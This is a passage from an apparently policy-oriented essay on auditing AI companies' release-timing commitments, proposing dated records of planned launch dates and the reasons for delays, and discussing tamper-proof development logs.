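The company could lodge its planned release date in the same way, with a reason for each later change. Managers could still give a false reason, but they would have to write it down at the time, and an investigator could later compare it with their messages. In the earlier example, the record would show a launch planned for 15 March and a failed test on 1 March. If the model still came out on 15 March, an auditor could identify a breach from little more than those two entries and the text of the rule. If it came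 out on 1 July, the record would help show whether the failed test or a shortage of servers had caused the delay.

Anthropic's policy includes a goal, called "eyes on everything", of keeping central logs of all critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for problems. These logs would help outsiders check a timing commitment only if evaluators could read them and the company could not secretly change them afterwards.
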